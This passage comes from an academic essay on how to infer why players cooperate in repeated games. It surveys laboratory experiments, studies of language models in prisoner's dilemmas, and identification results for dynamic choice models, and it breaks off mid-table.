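| Grim trigger, tit-for-tat, counting | 21 | 11 | 1 |
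| Grim trigger, tit-for-tat | 18 | 12 | – |

People clearly preferred to explain a defection as a punishment rather than as the end of a count. They may also have preferred harsh punishment to mild, but this is less certain, because random choices between the two would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 about 36 per cent of the time. In a fourth history, the player started defecting in the same round as its partner, so it could not have been responding to the partner's defection. Seventeen people drew the counting strategy that fit this history, but twelve drew grim trigger, which did not fit.

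The payment scheme may have strengthened this tendency. People earned $2 for each round their machine reproduced in a randomly chosen history, plus $5 if their machine exactly matched somebody else's. A person who thought both explanations were equally good therefore had a reason to pick the better-known one.

If people make the same inference during a game, they will be wary of testing a cooperative partner and may never find out that it would have forgiven them. But in every ambiguous history in the experiment, the player had already defected, so the results do not show what people conclude from unbroken cooperation.

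### Language models and the stated horizon

How to interpret a language model's recorded play depends on what information the prompt gave about the length of the game. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could exchange messages played fifteen rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and average cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent through the last round. The prompts gave the current round number but no information about the game's length, so a self-interested player that expected more rounds might also have cooperated in round fifteen. An earlier version of the paper mistakenly described the game as having a known maximum length, which would have made that cooperation hard to reconcile with self-interest. The revised paper corrects this and no longer treats the cooperation as a departure from equilibrium.

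The prompts in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) state that there will be ten rounds with the same player and give the current round number. Some opponents follow fixed strategies, so differences between models in those games cannot come from opponents changing strategy. If a model takes the stated length into account, a reputational motive cannot explain cooperation in round ten. Defection in round ten would not prove that the model had such a motive earlier, since a model that had defected from the start would do the same.

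Changing the stated horizon is a more direct test. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares games of a fixed length with games that continue with a stated probability. An instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more in the games without a fixed length, by 1.8 to 3.3 tokens depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. Smaller models, and models without instruction tuning, behaved the same in both.

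The larger model did not cut its cooperation in the last round of the fixed-length games, when a strategic player has most reason to, although its response looks like strategic reasoning. The paper concludes that the model associates a type of game with a way of playing and does not reason backwards from the end. If so, a drop in cooperation when the horizon changes is weaker evidence of a reputational motive in a language model than in a player known to reason about later rounds. The paper cites last-round defection by more capable models, so the failure to reason backwards may be limited to models of the sizes it tested.

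*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) also finds differences between models in games where players help others in the hope that third parties will help them later. When the game had a fixed end and players could not gossip, most models defected consistently, but GPT-4o Mini, an older chat model, cooperated 23 per cent of the time.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent repeatedly chooses how much to produce in competition with another firm. Each firm's best response to a rival's quantity *x* is (15 − *x*)/2, and their combined profit is highest when each produces 3.75. The agent raised its output to 4.5 in round nine and to 5.25 in the last round, which is the best response to a rival producing 4.5. The paper takes this as evidence that the agent has social preferences that fade as the game nears its end, but a self-interested agent protecting its reputation would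 show the same pattern.

The paper's account of punishment has a similar weakness. When the experimenters made the rival overproduce in round six, the agent produced 5.0, and the paper calculates how averse to inequality the agent would have to be to choose that amount. But 5.0 is also what each firm produces in the equilibrium of the one-shot game, since (15 − 5)/2 = 5, so the agent may just have stopped cooperating for a round. It returned to 3.75 after the rival cut its output.

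Changing the stated horizon also changes the prompt, and wording can affect play for reasons unrelated to incentives. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) warns that instructions heavily influence a model's choices. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes to check for such effects by keeping a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed while varying the persona, the description of the game and the format of the model's memory. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce framing effects by calling the two actions blue and yellow and not naming the game.

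These studies mostly report rates of cooperation, and very different strategies can have the same rate. But researchers could learn much more about a model's strategy than about a person's. A model usually receives the history as text, so researchers can invent a history, ask for the next move, and then repeat with a different history. This lets them reset even a grim-trigger player, which would otherwise never cooperate again after a defection. A ten-round game has 349,525 histories at which a player must choose, too many to test repeatedly, but a few dozen well-chosen ones would distinguish the candidate strategies most analysts consider.

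### Tit-for-tat for different reasons

Estimating that a player uses tit-for-tat does not show the analyst why, just as probing did not show the observer her opponent's motive. If the analyst lists both a committed tit-for-tat player and a self-interested one who uses tit-for-tat as long as another round may follow, she can estimate their combined share from open-ended games but not the share of each. A simplicity penalty would favour the committed player because its description is shorter, but a shorter description is not evidence about the people in the experiment.

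Play in a game with a known end may not distinguish a strategic player from a machine that counts rounds. In a five-round game, a strategic player might cooperate for four rounds and defect in the fifth. A machine that always defects from round five would make the same moves if its partner cooperated throughout. An eight-round game would separate them, since the machine would still defect in round five while the strategic player would have reason to wait.

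All of Engle-Warnick and Slonim's fixed-length games lasted five rounds, so their data don't allow this comparison. Their open-ended games give some reason to think that players count rounds. Both senders and receivers became less cooperative in later rounds, although the chance of another round was always 0.8. In one of the statistical models, the round number predicted the receivers' choices, but the sender's past behaviour did not.

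## Controlled experiments: behaviour when the future is removed

Engle-Warnick and Slonim's subjects stopped cooperating towards the end of their five-round games, as players would if they cooperated only for the sake of later rounds. Experimenters can examine this more closely by telling players which round is last. Self-interested players should then stop cooperating, while players who like cooperating should carry on, though some of them will also stop if they expect their partners to.

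### Why cooperation falls in a last round

Suppose a player earns 5 points if both players cooperate, 6 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Suppose also that mutual cooperation gives it satisfaction worth two extra points. If it thinks its partner will cooperate with probability *p*, then cooperating in the last round is worth 7*p* and defecting is worth 6*p* + (1 − *p*) = 5*p* + 1, so it cooperates only if *p* is at least one half. If every player in a group had these preferences but believed that most of the others cared only about points, they would all defect in the last round, producing the same record as a group of self-interested players.

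Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, point out that the same ambiguity affects comparisons between people who keep one partner and people who change partners every round. People usually cooperate less when partners change. Some may see no point in building a reputation with a stranger, but others may be willing to cooperate with anyone who does the same, and expect strangers to cooperate less.

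### Four answers from each player

Reuben and Suetens had one player move first in each round of their prisoner's dilemma, so the second mover did not have to guess the first mover's choice. The second mover said what they would do in four cases: if the first mover cooperated or defected, and in each case if the game continued or ended after that round. The first mover gave two answers, one for a continuing round and one for a last round. A computer then applied the answers that matched the actual situation. Players learned only their partner's actual move, so a second mover could plan to defect in the last round without revealing the plan.

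The table shows the main strategies and how often second movers chose them. Each cell gives the reply to cooperation, then the reply to defection.

| Second mover's strategy | Game continues | Last round | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | D, D | D, D | 44% |
| Reputation-building | C, D | D, D | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | C, D | C, D | 6% |
| Unconditional cooperation | C, C | C, C | 5% |
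| Other | various | various | 13% |

A reputation-builder and a strong reciprocator behave identically until the last round, when they differ only in how they reply to cooperation. Expectations can't affect that reply because the question states that the first mover has cooperated. Second movers cooperated with a cooperator in 48 per cent of their answers for continuing rounds and 21 per cent for last rounds. Reputation-building accounted for 57 per cent of all their cooperative actions, and strong reciprocity for 14 per cent.

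First movers' motives are harder to infer from their answers, because even a selfish first mover would cooperate in the last round if it expected the second mover to return the favour. Reuben and Suetens therefore treat a first mover's switch to defection as a sign that it expected the second mover to defect. Cooperation fell by 32.9 percentage points in the last round. They attribute 18.6 points of the fall to first movers who foresaw defection, 13.6 to second movers who had been cooperating strategically, and almost none to second movers responding to defection.

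The experiment had 180 subjects, but two thirds of them were in control groups, so the shares in the table are based on 30 second movers, and 6 per cent of that group is fewer than two people. The share of strong reciprocators understates how many people would cooperate when no further rounds remain, since 21 per cent of last-round answers rewarded a cooperator. Some of these answers came from unconditional cooperators, and others from people with more unusual plans, such as defecting until the last round and then reciprocating.

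The control groups tested whether asking for so many answers changed how people played. In one group, players knew before each round whether it was the last, and in the other, second movers also saw the first mover's choice before deciding. Reuben and Suetens found no significant differences, but with groups of this size they could have detected only large ones.

They chose the payoffs so that two players who knew each other to be self-interested could not sustain cooperation. Mutual cooperation paid 22, mutual defection 15, and defecting on a cooperator 33. By the grim-trigger formula, cooperation required at least a (33 − 22)/(33 − 15) = 0.611 chance of another round, and they set the chance at 0.6. A self-interested second mover might still gain by cooperating if it thought some first movers were true reciprocators. Under simplifying assumptions, believing that 2.8 per cent of first movers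 were reciprocators would be enough.

In their experiment on intrinsic and instrumental reciprocity, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter also told subjects whether a round was the last. Reuben and Suetens note that, unlike them, Cabral and colleagues did not ask players how they would respond to situations that might not arise, and used games in which self-interested players could sustain cooperation without any reciprocators.

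### Cooperating for the future when it doesn't pay

A third of the second movers may have cooperated because they had calculated that it would increase their earnings. Reuben and Suetens (2018), in *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, tested this explanation with a game in which cooperating could not do so. Two players played a sequential prisoner's dilemma once, and a coin toss decided whether they would play it a second and final time. Mutual defection paid 25, defecting on a cooperator 50, and cooperating with a defector 9. Mutual cooperation paid 37 in one version and 30 in the other.

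In the version where mutual cooperation earned 37 points, a second mover who rewarded cooperation in round one gave up 50 − 37 = 13 points. At best, this persuaded the first mover to cooperate again, which let the second mover take 50 points instead of 25 in round two. But round two took place only half the time, so the benefit averaged at most 12.5 points. Reciprocating and then defecting therefore lost at least half a point on average, whatever the second mover believed about its partner. In the version where mutual cooperation earned 30, it lost at least 7.5.

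The 142 subjects played the game once, then fifteen more times with randomly chosen partners. In the last five games, second movers still chose to reciprocate and then defect 19 per cent of the time when mutual cooperation paid 37, and 6 per cent of the time when it paid 30. In the version that paid 37, the rate had been 14 per cent when they were new to the game, so practice had not eliminated the mistake. They chose to reciprocate in both rounds 14 per cent of the time in each version.

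Experienced first movers cooperated only 9 per cent of the time when the payoff from mutual cooperation was 37, so the mistake of planning to reward cooperation lowered earnings by roughly a point a game, out of about 40. But Reuben and Suetens doubt that people chose this strategy just because they lost so little by it. Second movers would have earned more on average by defecting in round one and reciprocating in round two, but they chose that plan only 3 per cent of the time.

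This leaves two explanations. People may protect their reputation out of habit whenever they might meet somebody again, which serves them well in everyday life but not in this experiment. Or they may mildly dislike exploiting others. Reuben and Suetens illustrate the second explanation with Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequality aversion, in which a player loses β points of satisfaction for every point it is ahead. Defecting on a cooperator puts the second mover 50 − 9 = 41 points ahead. The table shows what each plan is worth if β is 0.2 and the second mover is sure that its partner will cooperate first and then reciprocate.

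| Plan | Mutual cooperation pays 37 | Mutual cooperation pays 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Reciprocate, then defect | 57.9 | 50.9 |
| Always reciprocate | 55.5 | 45.0 |

When mutual cooperation pays 37, this player does best to reciprocate and then defect, because they would feel bad about exploiting their partner and waiting avoids this half the time. When mutual cooperation pays 30, they do best to defect from the start. A population containing such players would choose the mistaken plan less often in the second version, as the subjects did. Habit alone doesn't predict this difference, unless something determines when people apply the habit.

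The four-answer method would label this player a reputation-builder, although its plan makes sense only because it dislikes exploiting people. A player who defects in the last round has shown that any intrinsic motive it has is too weak to outweigh the temptation in that round. A payoff-maximiser, or a player acting from habit, could also give the same answer. Reuben and Suetens suggest testing for habit by varying the chance of a second round while adjusting the payoffs so that the mistake always costs the same. If people reciprocated more when a second round was more likely, the cost of the mistake could not explain the difference.

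### Shrinking the temptation

A weak intrinsic motive to cooperate should show when cooperating costs very little. In *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Chakraborty therefore shrank all the payoffs over five rounds. Each round paid three quarters as much as the one before in one treatment, and a quarter as much in the other. This changes the weight of the future relative to the present, as a second discount factor does in inverse reinforcement learning. It also makes cooperating in the last round almost free, and players with different motives should behave differently there.

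In round one, mutual cooperation paid 2,000 points, mutual defection 1,200, defecting on a cooperator 2,600 and cooperating with a defector 200. Chakraborty compares four kinds of player:

| Motive | Source of extra satisfaction | Last-round cooperation if payoffs shrink faster |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | None | None in either treatment |
| Altruistic | A fraction of the partner's payoff | No change |
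| Dutiful | A fixed bonus for cooperating | More, whatever the partner does |
| Efficiency-seeking | A fixed bonus when both cooperate | More, if the player expects cooperation |

All four may cooperate early on for the sake of later rounds, and all have less reason to do so when payoffs shrink faster. They differ in round five. Defecting on a cooperator then gains 190 points if payoffs have fallen by a quarter each round, but only 2.3 points if they have fallen by three quarters. A fixed bonus of 100 points would outweigh the second gain but not the first. An altruist's satisfaction shrinks with the payoffs, so its decision is the same in both cases. It cooperates with a cooperator if it values the partner's points at a third or more of its own, since 2,000 + 2,000/3 equals 2,600 + 200/3.

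When each round's payoffs are a quarter of the previous round's, a selfish player always does better by defecting. Defecting in round one gains at least 600 points. Even if cooperating let the player exploit its partner in every later round, that would bring only 1,400 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/256), or about 465 points.

In the main experiment, 90 students each played eight games. Cooperation in round one was 41 per cent when payoffs shrank slowly and 27 per cent when they shrank fast. In round five the order reversed, with 12 per cent cooperating in the slow treatment and 23 per cent in the fast one. By the eighth game of the fast treatment, only 10 per cent cooperated in round one, when cooperating meant giving up more, but 25 per cent did in round five. Further sessions with 132 students showed the same reversal.

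The cheap cooperation depended on what the partner had just done. In the last two rounds of the fast treatment, players cooperated 61 per cent of the time after their partner cooperated and 12 per cent of the time after their partner defected. A sense of duty does not explain this difference, and carelessness about tiny sums doesn't explain it well either. Careless selfish players should cooperate at most half the time, but when both players had cooperated in round four, they cooperated 93 per cent of the time in round five.

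Chakraborty then estimated which mix of the four types best fit all the choices. Across different versions of the statistical model, 40 to 49 per cent of subjects were selfish, 36 to 45 per cent efficiency-seeking, 6 to 20 per cent altruistic and 1 to 4 per cent dutiful. These shares depend on which types the model includes, just as estimates of strategies depend on which strategies are included. For example, Chakraborty left out players with limited foresight to keep the model tractable.

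The estimated bonus for an efficiency-seeker is about 300 points, half of what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator in round one. If payoffs didn't shrink, an efficiency-seeker would defect in the last round, even against a partner who was certain to cooperate, and the four-answer method would classify that player as a reputation-builder. This may help explain why Reuben and Suetens found so few strong reciprocators in 2012, while Chakraborty found that selfish players were a minority. But the evidence for many of Chakraborty's efficiency-seekers is that they gave up less than one Canadian cent. This shows that they prefer mutual cooperation, but not strongly enough to keep them from defecting at ordinary stakes.

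### Adding cooperative players to the game

Some experimenters have instead tested the 1982 reputation model by controlling how likely a player is to meet a cooperative partner. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, used a lending game of eight rounds. In each round, a lender decided whether to lend, and a borrower who got a loan chose whether to repay it or keep the money. Most borrowers earned more by keeping it, but a small, known proportion had payoffs that made repaying better. The model predicts that the other borrowers will repay in the early rounds to pass for this cooperative type, then default more and more often.

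Behaviour roughly matched the prediction, but only on the assumption that about 17 per cent of borrowers would repay even though their payoffs gave them no reason to. Camerer and Weigelt call this a "homemade prior" because subjects bring it with them instead of learning it from the experimenter. Since the 17 per cent figure was chosen to fit the data, the match is weak support for the theory. However, *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2015) reports that Camerer and Weigelt then ran new sessions in which every borrower did better by defaulting. The model with a 17 per cent prior predicted those results surprisingly well.

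In *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, Ochs and Neral (1992) obtained results similar to Camerer and Weigelt's with the same payoffs, but when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour moved in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicted. No homemade prior of the kind Camerer and Weigelt proposed could explain this, and the size of the prior Camerer and Weigelt had estimated was inconsistent with the new data.

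The model's predictions about such changes can be counterintuitive. In a two-round lending game, not taken from either experiment, the borrower gets 5 for repaying a loan, 6 for keeping it and 1 if there is no loan. A selfish borrower that only sometimes repays the first loan must be indifferent between repaying and keeping the money. If the lender offers a second loan with probability *x* after a repayment, and never after a default, repaying is worth 5 + 6*x* + (1 − *x*) and defaulting is worth 6 + 1, so *x* must be 0.2. If keeping a loan pays 9 instead of 6, *x* must be 0.5. The lender has to offer the second loan more often when the borrower has more to gain by cheating, while the borrower's chance of repaying the first loan stays the same, because it depends on what makes the lender indifferent about offering the second. Real lenders and borrowers may well behave differently.

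Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by controlling whether subjects could build reputations and what they believed about their opponents. According to Chakraborty, they varied the chance that a subject's partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat, and subjects cooperated more when that chance was higher. Andreoni and Miller concluded that the model predicts cooperation well. But a group that could not build reputations also kept cooperating at a steady rate through 200 one-shot rounds. Some players seem to have a natural tendency to cooperate, and Andreoni and Miller suggest that subjects' beliefs about how common such players are may be accurate.

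### Individual players don't fit the pattern

Average cooperation can fall over time in the way the reputation model predicts even if few individuals fit the model. In *Cooperation without Reputation*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) had 40 people play twenty one-shot games, each against a new opponent, and 30 others play two ten-round games after some one-shot practice. Cooperation averaged 38 per cent in the first ten one-shot games and 22 per cent in the last ten. It averaged 52 per cent in the first ten-round game and 57 per cent in the second.

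The higher cooperation in the ten-round games seems to support the reputation model, but the model also predicts that a player will never return to cooperating after either player has defected, and that a selfish player will defect in the last round. Cooper and colleagues found that only 25 per cent of individual records and 3 of 30 pairs satisfied both conditions. In the equilibrium they examined, cooperation should start near 70 per cent and fall below 10 per cent by round five. Actual cooperation stayed above 50 per cent through round nine, and almost a quarter of players still cooperated in round ten.

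They also show that repetition can increase cooperation when nobody is building a reputation. In their game, mutual cooperation paid 800, mutual defection 350, defecting on a cooperator 1,000 and cooperating with a defector 0. Suppose a few players get a "warm glow" worth 250 whenever they cooperate, while the rest are selfish and always defect. In a one-shot game, a warm-glow player who cooperates rather than defecting gains 50 against another warm-glow player and loses 100 against a selfish one, so it cooperates only if at least two thirds of players are warm-glow players.

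In a ten-round game, a warm-glow player can cooperate in round one and continue only if its partner does. The player now earns 10 × 1,050 = 10,500 with another warm-glow player, instead of the 4,150 it would get by defecting from the start, and still loses only 100 with a selfish one. Cooperating in round one is therefore worthwhile if at least 1.6 per cent of players are the warm-glow type. If fewer than about 8 per cent are, selfish players do better by defecting in every round. An experimenter who compared the two games would see cooperation rise with repetition and might attribute the increase to reputation, even though only players who enjoy cooperating do so.

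Cooper and colleagues estimate from individuals' behaviour in the last ten one-shot games that 12.5 per cent of players were altruists. That is above 8 per cent, so selfish players probably had a reason to imitate altruists. The researchers conclude that neither altruism nor reputation-building alone explains the results.

### Showing players their partner's past

The reputation model depends on uncertainty about the partner's type, so cooperation should collapse once a player's record shows that the player is strategic. Cox and colleagues tested this with 264 subjects in a sequential prisoner's dilemma. Each subject played five ten-round games against different partners, then five more against new ones. In one treatment, both players could see each other's complete record from the first five games before playing. In the other, only the second mover could see the partner's record.

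When first movers could see the second mover's record, they cooperated in 61 per cent of rounds, compared with 53 per cent when they couldn't. Second movers were willing to reward cooperation 73 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent. The evidence for these increases is weak, with p-values of 0.063 and 0.071 in one-sided tests and about twice that in two-sided ones, but there is no sign of the fall that the theory predicted.

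Cox and colleagues also sorted second movers by their behaviour in the first five games. An "imitator" cooperated at first and then defected for good, as a strategic player in the 1982 model would. Twelve imitators were in the treatment that revealed their records to new partners. They should have stopped cooperating, because those partners knew what to expect. None switched to defecting from the start, and nine moved into a more cooperative category. Among first movers who had usually opened with defection, 73 per cent became trusting when they could see their partners' records, compared with 32 per cent when they couldn't.

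A record of cooperating for seven rounds and then defecting shows that a player is not committed to tit-for-tat, but also suggests that they will probably cooperate for several rounds next time. Cox and colleagues propose that people pay attention to the second inference. In their model, a player has a belief about when their partner will stop cooperating and tries to stop at the best time, without considering how the partner reasons about the player.

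With the observer's payoffs, such beliefs can sustain cooperation through round nine of a ten-round game. Suppose a player is deciding whether to defect now or one round later. Waiting gains it 4 points if its partner cooperates in both rounds (5 + 6 instead of 6 + 1) and otherwise loses it 1, so it should wait if it thinks the chance of the partner cooperating in both is at least 0.2. Suppose also that it starts the game believing its partner is equally likely to stop cooperating in any of the ten rounds or never. If both are still cooperating when they reach round nine, the partner is equally likely to stop in round nine, in round ten or never. The chance that the partner cooperates in both remaining rounds is therefore one third, which is above 0.2, so the player cooperates in round nine.

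This player cares only about points, and it defects in the last round, but it isn't trying to pass as a different type. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Kagel and McGee in which teams of two discussed their moves in a chat. The teams talked about defecting one round before their opponents did, and the chats contained no evidence that they were trying to imitate an irrational player. The four-answer method can't distinguish this motive from reputation-building, because both disappear when there are no future rounds.

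Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran a new one. The payoffs and length of the game significantly affected whether people cooperated at the start, contrary to what backward induction predicts. Chakraborty reports that when Embrey and colleagues simulated further learning in one eight-round game, more than 80 per cent of players still cooperated in round one after a thousand games. One might have expected that much experience to end this, as each player learned to stop cooperating a round earlier than the last opponent did.

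### From the laboratory to one opponent

These experiments can give the observer a better starting estimate than a guess. In the full results of the four-answer experiment, 48 per cent of second movers' answers rewarded cooperation while the game continued, and 29 per cent of those also rewarded it in the last round. If her opponent resembled those second movers, she would put the chance that it cooperates in an announced last round at 0.29 or lower, because an opponent that can't see her move would reciprocate only if it also expected her to cooperate. That is below the 0.4 she needs, so she should take the sure 3 points. However, the estimate comes from about fourteen people's worth of answers, in games that averaged fewer than three rounds, and an opponent that has cooperated for fifty rounds may be quite different.

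Clifton's Proposer could try the method on the Responder by asking for the lowest offer it would accept if more games followed, and the lowest if none did. An honest Responder would answer F + I to the first question and F to the second. Laboratory subjects have no reason to lie, because the computer acts on their answers and their partners never see the ones it doesn't use. But a Responder who knew that the Proposer would read both answers would claim a high F.

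An observer who watches an actual last round doesn't have to trust what the opponent says, but the opponent has to believe the announcement that the round is the last. Suppose the opponent is self-interested, has a discount factor of 0.9, and thinks the game will continue with probability *d*. It expects the observer to cooperate this round and to use grim trigger if there are more. Defecting gains it 1 point now but, if the game continues, loses it 4 points in every later round, a loss with a present value of 0.9 × 4/(1 − 0.9) = 36. It will keep cooperating if 36*d* is at least 1, so believing there is about a 2.8 per cent chance of further rounds is enough to make it behave like a player who enjoys cooperating.

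Cooper and colleagues arranged their one-shot games so that no player's choice could affect anyone that player would meet later, and gave subjects the full schedule of pairings so that they could check. Even so, subjects who believe the instructions may still act from habit, and some odd choices have no social motive. *Facing the Grim Truth* describes people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots. Some defected after cooperating, perhaps because they expected the game to end, and others made the strategic error of cooperating after they had defected.

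Subjects who suspect that their choices will matter later are sometimes right. Before the first five games, Cox and colleagues told subjects that a second experiment would follow, but not that new partners might see how they had played. The researchers reasonably assumed that subjects would see no benefit in cooperating in the final round of those games, but a subject who had guessed the plan would have had a reason to cooperate.

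The harm from overlooking such doubts depends on the game. In Clifton's example, a Responder with F = 0.05 and I = 0.15 who puts the chance of future games at two thirds will refuse offers below 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The Proposer will conclude that F is 0.15 and offer slightly more than that. The Responder accepts this even in a game it knows to be the last, so the Proposer loses only the 0.10 she could have saved. A false announcement of the last round can hurt the observer more. If her opponent cooperates because it doubts the announcement, she may conclude that it enjoys cooperating and turn down the sure 3 points in the real last round. If the opponent no longer has doubts by then, she gets only 1 point.

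## Tests of prediction: what happens when the game changes

Suppose three players have each cooperated in every round of the observer's game, which has a discount factor of 0.8. The first is committed to tit-for-tat. The second cares only about points, and cooperates because it believes a single defection would permanently end its partner's cooperation. The third, an intrinsic reciprocator, holds the same belief but also gets two extra points of satisfaction whenever both players cooperate. The table gives each player's next move after each of five changes to the game, assuming the reciprocator still expects its partner to cooperate.

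| Change | Committed to tit-for-tat | Protecting a reputation | Intrinsic reciprocator | Do all three agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last round announced | C | D | C | No |
| Discount factor falls below 0.2 | C | D | C | No |
| All points multiplied by ten | C | C | C | **Yes** |
| One new partner for the rest of the game | C | C | C | **Yes** |
| A new, anonymous partner every round | C | D | C | No |

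An observer can forecast the next move in the two "yes" rows without knowing which player she faces, but that agreement is fragile. With the stakes multiplied by ten, the reciprocator gets 50 + 2 = 52 from mutual cooperation and 60 from defecting on a cooperator, so it would now defect in a one-round game. It keeps cooperating only because of the prospect of future rounds, and only if its discount factor is at least (60 − 52)/(60 − 10) = 0.16. If the organiser multiplies the stakes and also announces the last round, both the reciprocator and the reputation-builder defect.

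The new-partner row depends on what the players believe about newcomers. If a newcomer either uses grim trigger or always defects, the reputation-builder opens with cooperation when it puts the chance of grim trigger at 1/16 or more, and the reciprocator does so at 1/26 or more. Tit-for-tat has no rule for a partner whose last move is unknown, so the table assumes that it treats every anonymous partner as new.

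Expectations also matter in the "no" rows. A reciprocator that thinks its partner is less than 50% likely to cooperate makes the same move as the reputation-builder.

### Which predictions survive not knowing the payoffs

Economists have a general version of this table for dynamic discrete choice models, in which an agent repeatedly picks from a fixed list of actions. Its payoff depends on the action, a state the researcher observes, and a random shock only the agent sees. The researcher usually assumes she knows the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks. Even then, behaviour leaves one payoff undetermined in each state, the same freedom that Cao and colleagues found in inverse reinforcement learning.

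*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) derives exact conditions under which a counterfactual prediction is identified, meaning that it is the same for every model that fits the data. The conditions cover almost any change to the model, and researchers can check them without first determining the payoffs.

For example, suppose a firm chooses each period whether to be active in a market. If active, it earns revenue of 2 and pays a fixed cost, plus an entry cost if it was out of the market the period before. When it leaves, it collects a scrap value. *Identification and counterfactuals in dynamic models of market entry and exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2014) shows that the usual data cannot separate the fixed cost, the entry cost and the scrap value.

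To see why, suppose the entry cost and the scrap value both rise by *k*, and the fixed cost falls by (1 − δ)*k*. The firm pays *k* more to enter and gets *k* back when it leaves, and the lower fixed cost exactly compensates it for the wait. Every plan is worth the same as before to a firm starting outside the market, and *k* more to a firm starting inside it, so behaviour doesn't change. With δ = 0.8 and *k* = 5, a firm with fixed cost 1, entry cost 2 and scrap value 0 acts exactly like a firm with fixed cost 0, entry cost 7 and scrap value 5.

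The table shows how the two firms respond to three changes. (The calculation uses the standard extreme-value distribution for the shocks.)

| | Costs 1 and 2, scrap value 0 | Costs 0 and 7, scrap value 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 90% stay, 55% enter | 90% stay, 55% enter |
| Subsidy of 1 for each entry | 83% stay, 64% enter | 83% stay, 64% enter |
| Subsidy of half the entry cost | 83% stay, 64% enter | 54% stay, 84% enter |
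| Discount factor falls to 0.5 | 84% stay, 41% enter | 43% stay, 9% enter |

A subsidy of 1 lowers both entry costs by the same amount, so the difference between the firms is still *k* and they still act alike. Halving the entry cost lowers it by 1 for one firm and by 3.5 for the other. The second firm can then enter for 3.5 and collect 5 on exit, so it keeps entering and leaving. In their simulation of a proportional subsidy, Kalouptsidi and colleagues find the same exaggerated turnover when a researcher wrongly sets the fixed cost to zero. Wrongly setting the scrap value to zero instead can even make the prediction go in the wrong direction.

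When the discount factor changes, the two firms no longer match because a different fixed cost would now be needed to compensate for waiting.

More generally, the two papers and the work they build on sort changes as follows:

- Adding a known amount to payoffs gives an identified prediction of behaviour.
- So does removing an action, though there is a further condition if some states disappear with it. The adjustments that hide the true payoffs cancel along every path, so they still cancel when the agent has fewer paths to choose from.
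- Changing how actions lead to future states generally gives an unidentified prediction.
- Changing part of the payoffs by a percentage, or giving one group of agents another group's payoffs, is identified only in special cases.

Announcing a last round counts as a change to future states, because cooperating no longer leads to another round. Multiplying the value of everything a player cares about by ten would be harmless, but an organiser can multiply only the points, which makes them count for more relative to the player's taste for cooperating.

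Assumptions about the form of the payoffs can identify some predictions that would otherwise be unidentified. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that most published forecasts of the effects of more volatile market conditions are identified under the assumptions made in those studies. The forecasts are only as reliable as those assumptions, which can be wrong. An earlier study of American farmland had set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues rejected that restriction after using land prices as extra evidence of what fields were worth to their owners. The restricted and unrestricted models still predicted the same long-run response to crop returns, but they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, which resembles a fertiliser tax.

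These results all concern one decision-maker in a fixed environment. In a game, even predictions about a fixed subsidy may be unidentified, because the subsidy changes what the other players do, and so changes what each player's own actions lead to. Predictions are generally unidentified for changes of that kind.

### Predicting a laboratory market and then running it

The theory shows that a forecast can be wrong, but not how wrong it is with real players. In *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, Salz and Vespa (2020) measured the error by estimating payoffs from one laboratory game, predicting behaviour in another, and then running the second game.

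Two firms start in a market. When both are in, each chooses a low or a high quantity, which amounts to a prisoner's dilemma. In the middle version of the game, each earns 85 points if both choose low and 50 if both choose high. If they choose differently, the high producer earns 110 and the low producer 25. After seeing the result, each firm decides whether to be in the market next period. A firm that leaves collects a random scrap value, and a firm that enters pays a partly random fee. The discount factor is 0.8.

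The estimator used only the entry and exit decisions, and it assumed a Markov equilibrium, in which firms can't punish past behaviour and so always choose the high quantity. Collusion would bias its estimate of *B*, the damage a rival does, downward. In the underlying units, a firm facing a rival in the middle version earns 2 × 0.25 − *B* if both choose high, and the true *B* is 0.6. If both collude on the low quantity, each earns 0.25. An analyst who assumes they chose high will infer a *B* of only 0.25. While the collusion holds, firms that would compete fiercely without it look the same as non-colluding firms that barely compete.

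The experiment had three versions of the game, with a market-size parameter *A* of 0.05, 0.25 or 0.40. Collusion could be an equilibrium in the two smaller markets, where it would have raised profits by about 450 and 76 per cent respectively, but not in the largest. Each version also had a control in which firms did not choose quantities and automatically received the payoffs for both choosing high, so collusion could not cause forecasts to fail there. About 250 students each played sixteen games with changing partners.

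The estimates were poor in every case. Estimates of *B* ranged from 0.05 to 0.11 when firms could collude and from 0.19 to 0.22 when they couldn't. Estimates of the fixed part of the entry fee, whose true value is 0.15, ranged from 0.43 to 0.56. The table gives the average percentage error in the predicted value of a firm. In the last two columns, Salz and Vespa corrected the other parameters using data from the new game, so the remaining error comes only from *B*, which collusion distorts.

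| Market size estimated → predicted | Full forecast, quantity choice | Full forecast, control | Error from *B*, quantity choice | Error from *B*, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
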